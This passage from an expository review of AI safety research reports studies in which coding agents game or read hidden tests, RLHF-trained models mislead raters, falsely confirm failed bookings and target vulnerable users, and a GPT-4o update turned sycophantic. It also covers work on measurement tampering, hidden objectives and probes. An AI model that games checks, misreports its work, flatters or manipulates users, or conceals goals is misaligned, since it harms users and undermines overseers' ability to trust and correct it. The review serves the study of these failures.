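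Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible tests. This should close the gap if the agents can program the combinations and only lack tests for them. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which suggests that the agents found the combinations difficult to program. Even a small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the hidden tests are also finite.

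### A library that the tests never touched

Hidden tests can only catch failures that show up in a program's behaviour. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) looked for a failure that such tests would miss. They gave a coding agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, a working interactive table written with one web toolkit and asked it to rebuild the table for another toolkit as a library of reusable parts. A library does nothing until an application uses it, so the 222 tests ran on a demo page and could check only the demo, although the user wanted the library.

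In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In twelve others, it could run them and see which failed but couldn't read their code. Half the runs in each group used Claude Opus 4.7 and half used GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues then checked four parts of each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation.

| | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with one of the four parts missing or unused |
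|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Had access but never ran them | 1 | 161 | 0 |
| Ran the tests | 11 | 221–222 | 7 |

In those seven runs, the agent had written the tested behaviour directly into the demo. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the library with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the demo wasn't using the library for it. The same change in a Claude run made 12 of the 29 tests fail. In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent reported that it had finished, but it had produced only a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

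Several innocent explanations for the failure don't fit the evidence. The tests were correct, since the original table passes all 222 of them. The agent could run the original to see how it behaved, and the written task explicitly required reusable parts instead of a single demo. The agents were also able to build libraries, and did so in every run without tests. Ma and colleagues discuss whether the failure was one of integrity or competence. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it deliberately aimed at the tests. But agents also described complete libraries that didn't exist, and may not have noticed what was missing.

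The comparison can't separate the effect of the tests from any effect of having to build a demo. In the six runs without tests, no agent built a demo, so Ma and colleagues added one afterwards to score the work. Having to build a demo might itself lead an agent to put code in the demo, whether or not it is trying to raise its score. Runs that required a demo but withheld the tests would show how much of the effect comes from the tests. The study shows that the failure happens, but two models with three runs each per condition are too few to show how common it is.

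### How an agent reached a passing result

Unlike the shortcut in *Building to the Test*, which was visible in the finished code, some shortcuts are visible only in what the agent did along the way. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded which programs an agent ran, which files it opened and which internet hosts it contacted, without relying on the agent's own log. The study ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. Each task came with guidance from experts in the field, including instructions and scripts.

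In 88 combinations of a task and a model, all three runs passed every test. Two researchers read the recordings of these runs and flagged 16 combinations (18.2%) for activity unrelated to the task, and 15 (17.0%) because the agent reached the result without the domain knowledge in the guidance. In six combinations, all with the same DeepSeek model, the agent had read the benchmark's test files. In two, it had run the benchmark's own solution instead of working out the answer.

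These percentages overstate how often unrelated activity occurs in a single run, because one run out of three was enough to flag a combination. If each of the 16 flagged combinations had only one such run, the rate per run would be 16/264, or about 6%. The models also differed widely, with unrelated activity flagged in 11 of 27 combinations for the DeepSeek model but only 2 of 40 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

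The flags also cover behaviour that many users would accept. In a task to find fabricated entries in a bibliography, the researchers counted one agent's web search as unrelated activity because the task hadn't asked for it, though searching the web is a sensible way to check a citation. The same agent ignored the more important part of the guidance, which was to look up each entry's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. It searched for titles instead and decided that three entries were fake, partly because their DOIs looked odd. It was right, but it might have missed a fabricated entry that used a real paper's title. One of the scripts in the guidance also failed because the software it needed wasn't installed, so the agent couldn't have followed the guidance completely.

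### Pursuing the proxy, misreading the request or trusting a faulty test

An agent that scores well on a proxy but misses the goal may be pursuing the proxy. It may also have interpreted an ambiguous request reasonably, or acted on false information from a faulty test or tool. These explanations can be hard to tell apart, as a case from *ImpossibleBench* shows. Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated names for its settings, but an altered test required the outdated setting to take priority. The agent wrote code that passed the test and said it was preserving compatibility with older versions. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

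In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026), an agent at a fictional asset manager in Hong Kong had to email clients a quarterly update, while a simulated manager complained six times that it was reaching too few people. In one condition, its instructions said that only existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing were eligible. In the other, they said only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting. The model, the data and the manager's messages were the same in both conditions. The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the eligibility rules and in 13 of 15 without them. Most of the breaches under the vague instructions therefore depended on the missing rules, and would be poor evidence that the agent cared more about reaching people than about following its instructions.

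Voroshilov's simulated environment also provides an example of faulty tools. During pilot runs, it returned wrong results in four ways without any error message:

- If the agent used a form of query that the database didn't recognise, it got an empty list, as if nobody matched.
- If the agent misspelled the name of a field, the database ignored that filter and returned every contact.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures.
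- Broad searches returned the fifty contacts with the best records, so the agent couldn't reach ineligible people however hard it tried.

The misspelling fault could make a careful agent look reckless, because the agent had reason to think the filter had worked, while the fault in broad searches made any agent look safe. No failed test revealed the fault in broad searches, which Voroshilov found by looking for ways the environment might be protecting the agent. He invalidated six pilot runs, discarded another 45, and wrote 15 checks that now run before each experiment. The results still come from a single author with a commercial interest in AI governance, who used one model for nearly all the runs and did the scoring alone.

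To separate the three explanations, a tester can repeat the task with one thing changed at a time. Suppose an agent prints "backup finished" after a corrupt backup. The tester can repair the backup tool, or can add an instruction to print the message only when the backup is intact:

| Why the agent printed the message | After the repair | After the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The tool wrongly reported success | Stops | Continues |
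| The request seemed to ask for a message every night | Continues | Stops |
| The agent pursues messages | Continues | Continues |

More than one cause may be at work, so the tester should also make both changes in the same run, giving the agent a clear request, working tools and an honest alternative, such as reporting that the backup failed. If the agent still prints a false message, it is probably pursuing the message itself. Taking away the reward for messages is a less reliable check, because the agent may have learned the habit in training. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right even when that no longer earned the reward.

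The added instruction should say what the user wants without suggesting that someone will check. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put models in charge of a simulated computer system to see whether the models would seek power. They found little power-seeking and more attempts to satisfy the tests without doing the task properly. In one condition, they warned the models that "gaming tests will be noted". A model that takes fewer shortcuts after such a warning may have understood the request better, or it may expect to be caught. A tester can distinguish these explanations by stating only the requirement in one set of runs and adding the warning in another.

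The *ImpossibleBench* runs closest to the decisive condition are those in which agents had strict instructions and could ask for a human. Zhong and colleagues had also removed altered tests that the original correct solution could pass. GPT-5 still took a shortcut in 9% of these tasks, compared with 54% when it had no way to stop. Some of the cases in the 9% may be misreadings like the one about older versions, but they are better evidence that the model was trying to pass the tests than the cases in the 54%.

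## Evidence from raters and users who cannot check the result

Raters often can't check a language model's answers as thoroughly as tests can check code. In theory, training on their ratings can then teach a model to make its answers look better without improving them, for instance through deceptive inflation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real raters.

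### Raters working against the clock

In the question-answering task, a model read a long text, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues knew which answers and programs were correct because readers without a time limit had already settled the answers to the questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

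Wen and colleagues trained small models from 2023 with three rewards. Two came from reward models for question answering. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated more strongly with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

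| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which problems it got wrong. In the second row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

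Raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work as the original models'. They used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models' mistakes were harder to find. Their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and their programs were more tangled. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its layout made the mistake easy to spot.

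As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards for true correctness. The models became more accurate, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, made the errors convincing.

### A judge without the text

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code for the original paper's question-answering experiment cut each text to 482 tokens, although the texts averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened texts no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the text. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The model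 usually couldn't work out the right answer during training, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could improve only how the argument sounded.

They then repaired the Chatbot Arena version by giving both models the whole text, replacing the trained model with the newer Llama 3.1 and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn correct answers, but the fall in accuracy also depended on using the older model or on making it answer without reasoning first.

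*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply that popular training software often shortens texts and that people with little time can't check a long document either. The second point is a fair defence of the reward model, since the theory is about judges who lack evidence, but it doesn't cover the model in training, which also lacked the evidence. The experiment shows that training can make an uninformed model's errors more convincing, but not that a model able to find the right answer would learn to mislead people instead.

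The critique doesn't overturn all of the original result. Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three versions and didn't repeat the study with human raters. Their improved model still got 28% of answers wrong, and nobody measured whether people would notice the errors. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect there.

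*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern by measuring misleading language instead of wrong answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In a set of marketplace conversations, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common.

### Users who reward a false confirmation

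In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

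None of the simulated users could see the error, so the same false confirmation could work on all of them. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognise them from the user description at the start of the conversation. Their descriptions usually suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't require such an obvious clue.

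Harm confined to a small group is easy to miss. If a model encourages every user in the 2% and nobody else, a tester who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harm. A benchmark may not include anyone from the group. Williams and colleagues found that the therapist model trained with a user population that was 2% susceptible scored the same as the original model on tests of flattery and toxic language.

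A model has fewer chances to target paid raters in this way, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they tested only simulated users, which they had designed to give exploitable feedback. The experiments show what training can do with such feedback, but they can't measure how much of it real users give.

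*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, shows that ratings can mislead even when the people giving them aren't gullible. The developers trained programs to predict when a user would press thumbs-up. Users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question but did rate the final answer, so the programs scored long answers above questions. Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the programs scored flattery highly too. Training on these predictions could teach a chatbot to stop asking what the user meant. After an experiment with the predictions failed, the developers used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses.

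### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. These ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

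None of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured flattery. Its general evaluations mostly looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

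The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it partly measured what training had rewarded. If ratings favour flattery, a model that flatters more will do better in both training and the test.

OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even if the A/B test results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. These measures depend partly on people's judgement, and acting on a false alarm would delay a useful update.

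The case is consistent with the theory, but it can't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI withdrew all the changes together, so a return to normal behaviour shows only that something in the update was responsible. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train versions with and without each change and test them on the same conversations. Three changes would require eight versions, because a change might cause trouble only in combination with another. OpenAI's account reports no such comparison. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but this is an informed opinion about the cause rather than an experimental result.

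### Mixing cheap and expensive judgements

Lang and colleagues suggested combining some fully informed ratings with cheaper ones, but averaging the two may not be enough. In their CUDA example, with r = 1 and h = 0.5, a rater who sees only the log gives a hidden failure −2, while a rater who sees everything gives it −5. Both give a logged failure −4. If the learned score is the average of all the ratings, a hidden failure scores lower than a logged one only when more than two-thirds of the ratings come from fully informed raters. If the budget allows fewer fully informed ratings, they need extra weight.

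Training on the expensive judgements last is one way to give them more influence. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested this on questions with two possible answers. A small model supplied the cheap labels, which contained errors. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained first on these and then on correct labels. Mallen and Belrose assumed that a correct label cost one unit and a cheap one a tenth of a unit, and looked for the best mixture at each budget:

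| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of 257, a mixture of exactly nine cheap labels to one correct label would contain about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, and each kind would take roughly half the money. With a budget of 1,025, the cheap labels would take only about 4% of the money. Larger models generally needed fewer correct labels. Ten correct labels were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though differences in how OpenAI trains its models may have contributed.

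A labeling budget can improve accuracy more if the expensive labels go to the questions the model is least certain about. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Training also has to stop while someone labels the chosen questions. The method may overlook confident mistakes, which raters are most likely to believe.

These results are encouraging about cost, but the setting is easier than RLHF. The cheap labels were fixed before the larger model began training, so it couldn't change its behaviour to cause more labelling errors. In RLHF, the model writes the answers that people judge and can learn which mistakes they miss. Mallen and Belrose also say that their tasks draw on knowledge the models already had, and that they didn't test ways of reaching more than 99% accuracy.

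### More time, better tools and AI help

The programming raters in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code and earn up to $9 for a correct verdict, yet after the model was trained, they were wrong 45.7% of the time. Because the model had been trained to pass simple tests, running additional simple tests would give raters little extra protection. They would need harder tests or more time to read the program. The study didn't vary the time limit, so it doesn't show how much extra time would help.

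Giving the judge the missing evidence can make a large difference. In the repaired question-answering experiment, accuracy rose from near chance to 72% when the judge had the full text. But the trained model got the text too, so the result doesn't show how much the judge's access alone would help. Each run with the longer texts also needed about eight of Nvidia's A100 processors for three days, and Chandna and colleagues could do only one run at a time.

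AI systems can check conversations more cheaply than people can, but they also miss problems. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful responses before training. This often reduced the harm but discarded much of the training data. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding standard safety data to the training mix was less effective. Even when it made up three-quarters of the data, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's benchmark scores.

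Another approach is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments from 2024 in which more persuasive debaters helped judges with limited information reach better decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a benefit when AI systems provide the feedback in training, but this doesn't show that debate helps human raters. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested aids for raters on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that helps people find ordinary mistakes may not help them find the ones that survived training because people missed them.

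### Whether the model knows the truth

When raters approve more wrong answers after training, their ratings have diverged from the intended goal. That alone doesn't show that the model represents the truth and hides it. In the question-answering experiment, the model couldn't have determined the right answer from most of the shortened texts. In programming, training could have favoured dense programs that pass simple tests even if the model had no estimate of whether they were correct.

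The booking experiment is better evidence because the model had received the error message. But the tool failed throughout this setting, so the model could have learned to confirm every booking without using the message. A tester could check this by running the same conversations with a working tool. If the model talked users out of booking only after an error, its behaviour would have to depend on the error. The test still wouldn't show whether the model represented the user's false belief or had simply learned which reply to give after an error.

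The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. When Williams and colleagues asked the trained therapist model to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it sometimes wrote openly about manipulating them. The researchers caution that this text may not reflect how the model reached its reply. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines only the behaviour of models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, not what they represent.

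Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of deception in their models' internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models. The models may have had no internal record of which answers were wrong, or the method may have failed to find one.

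## Experiments on reading a model's knowledge and goals from the inside

People who can't see the state may be able to learn about it from a model. If a model correctly predicts what a camera will show after a long, complicated series of actions, its internal calculations probably represent things that the camera doesn't show. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report these things.

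### The diamond and the camera

In one example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. The vault's equipment is too complicated for people to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's recording so far and a possible series of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People judge which videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

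Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The video would look the same as if the diamond were safe. The owner could install more cameras, but the system might then find a plan that fools all of them.

To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train the reporter on cases they understand well enough to answer correctly, and hope it also answers correctly in cases they don't understand.

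Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor's calculations represent about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label the case correctly? |
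|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tampers with the camera clumsily and takes it | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tampers undetectably and takes it | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, for which there are no reliable labels, so more data from the other rows can't show whether training has produced the human simulator or the direct translator. Mistakes in the labels can also favor the simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong, a human simulator that makes the same mistakes matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990.

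### A person who tries to fool other people

One proposed fix is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool someone watching the video, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one, and the observer thinks to check three others. The observer believes the diamond is safe, but the operator knows it isn't. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the wrong answer, so training should favour the direct translator.

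Christiano and colleagues then describe a reporter that defeats this fix. It simulates a more careful person who checks for all 100 weaknesses, so its answers match the operator's labels. But its answers still reflect only what people can understand. If the AI system later tampers with the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows, this reporter will report that the diamond is safe.

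Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But a direct translator could be even more complicated. If the predictor represents the room as individual atoms, the translator needs a way to recognise a diamond among them. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising the reporter's computation time, because a direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done.

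They reject a method if they can describe any possible case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want a method that would still work for systems far more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built an experimental version of the problem. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that they indicate success when the intended outcome hasn't happened. Their vault is a short Python program with a diamond in a list. A protector and a robber each run some code, and three sensors then report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond,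 but all three sensors still indicate that it is there, because the vault contains a rock as hard as a diamond and the protector has rewritten the shine and text sensors.

The training data contain 5,000 trusted examples, in which the code is simple and the sensors are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In half of the untrusted examples, all three sensors report a diamond, but in a fifth of these the diamond is gone. The detection methods have no labels identifying those cases.

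A small language model first learns to predict the sensor readings from the code. The researchers then look for a difference between real and fake successes in its activations, the numbers that it computes between input and output. They mostly use probes, which are simple formulas that take a weighted sum of activations. Their methods include the following:

- Probing for evidence of tampering. The probe learns to tell untrusted examples in which the sensors disagree from trusted examples. Disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and successful attempts may look similar inside the model.
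- Dirtiness probing. Among examples in which every sensor reports a diamond, the probe learns to tell trusted from untrusted ones. The hope is that fake successes look less like the trusted examples than real ones do.
- Probing after concept erasure. The researchers remove the information about whether all the sensors reported a diamond, then train a probe on the trusted examples.
- Exclusion fine-tuning. The whole model trains again, but on untrusted examples where all the sensors report a diamond, it learns to predict only the individual readings and not whether they are all positive.

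The score is the probability that a method ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond task, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The paper contradicts itself about how close the methods come to what a probe could achieve if trained on the true answers. According to its results section, no method comes close, but its summary table lists four that do.

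A score of 0.93 can still mean discarding many real successes. If the scores for real and fake cases followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that let through 5% of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real successes. Filtering the untrusted examples with that threshold would reduce the share of fakes among apparent successes from 20% to just under 2%. Roger and colleagues set such a threshold without using the true answers. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

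The methods did less well on the other three tasks. In one, an AI in a story has to make a profit and may deceive the auditor who checks its bank account. Probing for evidence of tampering worked best there but was far from perfect. It also beat the simple baselines on an artificial task about edited texts. The last task, which is the closest to a problem developers face today, was to judge whether a program was correct, with unit tests as the sensors. No method did significantly better than the simple baselines on this task. The model was poor at predicting the test results, and the data had no examples of failed tampering that left strong evidence behind.

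The best method needs an agent whose tampering sometimes fails. Suppose an agent steals the diamond and tries to tamper with three sensors, succeeding independently with each 80% of the time. The sensors will disagree in 48% of its attempts. If it succeeds with each 99% of the time, they will disagree in only about 3%. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering by hand or train a model to produce them.

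This method can also imitate people. In one version of the story task, the text says whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Probing failed on this version, apparently because the probe learned to detect whether the auditor would notice tampering instead of whether there was any. This is close to the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described. Training the whole model to look for evidence worked much better than adding a probe to a model that had already learned to predict the measurements, and some versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

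The examples in all these tasks were fixed in advance, so no agent was trying to avoid detection. If developers rewarded an agent for passing the detector, it might learn to tamper in ways the detector missed.

### Later work on detection

*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the datasets, said that tampering was probably the most important and tractable form of the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge. A commenter objected that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people will want AI systems to do. A disk's owner can check a backup in several independent ways, but it is harder to think of three independent ways to check whether an essay is honest.

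*ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) trains a group of classifiers to fit the training data but disagree on selected new examples, so that each learns a different rule. One might learn to detect the diamond and another to detect what the sensors show. Someone still has to decide which classifier has learned the intended rule. The paper reports strong performance on detecting measurement tampering and calls this an early positive sign. The method's developers have a patent pending on it.

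### Looking for a hidden objective

A tester may want to know a model's goals as well as what it knows. In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden objective and see whether people who don't know the objective can find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this, and three of four teams found the objective. People can play the same game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

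In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can investigate many models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter users, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some write code that returns the expected test results for problems they can't solve. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All had further training to stop them from confessing.

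The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each condition covered 16 investigations of every model. Some of the results were

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
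| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the investigator has started, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. When the investigator had the model write messages as if it were a user, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With the message-writing tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another, while tools for reading or changing activations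 didn't help.

Such tools did help in some other cases. The investigator detected one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16 investigations by chatting with it. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. But with two of the tools that used only prompts, it succeeded in 15.

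The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. When models had been penalised for confessing, tools that used activations did about 3.5 points worse than chat alone on models trained on documents, and 3.8 points worse on models trained on conversations. With the milder training, these tools raised the success rate for models trained on documents from 40.2% to 46.9%. The models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing were the hardest to audit. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

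Evidence from inside a model is useful only if the investigator can interpret it. In the model that faked test results, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features related to programming competitions, but the investigator, Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A good tool could therefore look useless because the investigator was weak. A more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence.

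The success rates also indicate how much a clean audit should reassure a tester. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that probability to 4.5% if the audit finds 58% of hidden objectives, but only to 8% if it finds 22%. Real audits would also raise some false alarms, but AuditBench doesn't measure how often, because every model in it has something to find.

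### Confessions and written reasoning

A simpler way to learn a model's goal is to ask the model. The AuditBench models often admitted their hidden behaviour before they were trained not to confess, but rarely did afterwards, although they still behaved the same way. A model's failure to admit a hidden goal is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't have one. Confessions can also be false. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make models more honest, the models often admitted to misbehaviour that wasn't there, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

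Training can also shape the reasoning that a model writes before answering. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may stop writing about it without cheating less. Written reasoning is still useful when it mentions something that a tester can check independently. If an agent writes "the disk is unplugged, so I'll print the message myself", the tester has a reason to check the disk. If the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the tester still has to check the backup.

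### Knowing the better action and taking another

Even an accurate reading of what a model represents may not reveal what it will do. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open models on two tasks. In one, an agent has 24 steps to cross a five-by-five grid. It can see only the neighbouring cells, but it remembers those it has already seen. In the other, it shops on a simulated website. Agents often got stuck repeating the same two moves. The smallest model did so in 81% of its attempts at the grid.

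Luo and colleagues trained a probe to read from a model's activations which available action was better. In the grid, the better action was the one that left the shortest route to the goal on the map seen so far. In the shop, they estimated the value of each click by letting the agent continue from it 40 times. They then compared the probe's choice with the agent's:

| Task and model | Probe picks the better action | Agent picks the better action | Probe and agent agree at most |
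|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 41.4% | 39.9% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 48.7% | 47.8% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3% | 55.2% | 47.5% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 80.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The last column adds the cases in which both were right to those in which both were wrong, even though they may have made different mistakes. In the shop, a tester using the probe to predict the agent's next click would therefore have been right at most about half the time.

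A probe can sometimes work out an answer that the model never computed. Luo and colleagues checked for this by comparing the probe with a simple rule that picks the action closest to the goal and ignores obstacles. The probe still picked the right action when the agent had to take a detour and this rule failed. That makes it more likely that the model had computed something about the value of each action, but doesn't show that the model used the result to choose an action.

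To test whether the information could affect the choice, they changed the activations while the agent was running. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe reads had little consistent effect. A second method learned how activations normally differ when one action is better than another, then added a similar difference. This shifted the agent's preferences more reliably, especially in the later layers. On 100 test grids, it raised the smallest model's success rate from 14% to 30% and the largest model's from 59% to 68%. Some of this gain may have come from the system also replacing illegal moves in the grid with the best legal move according to the probe. Average rewards in the shop rose for all three models.

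These results make it harder to say whether a model that misleads people knows the truth. Suppose a probe shows that an agent's activations represent a backup as corrupt, but the agent still prints "backup finished". The agent may be trying to mislead the owner, or the information may not have influenced its choice. Likewise, a tester might find a representation of an undesirable goal that has no effect on what the agent does.

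These findings come from small models and two simple tasks. Luo and colleagues also trained their probe using known correct answers, which someone trying to discover an agent's goal wouldn't have.

### When nobody planted the answer

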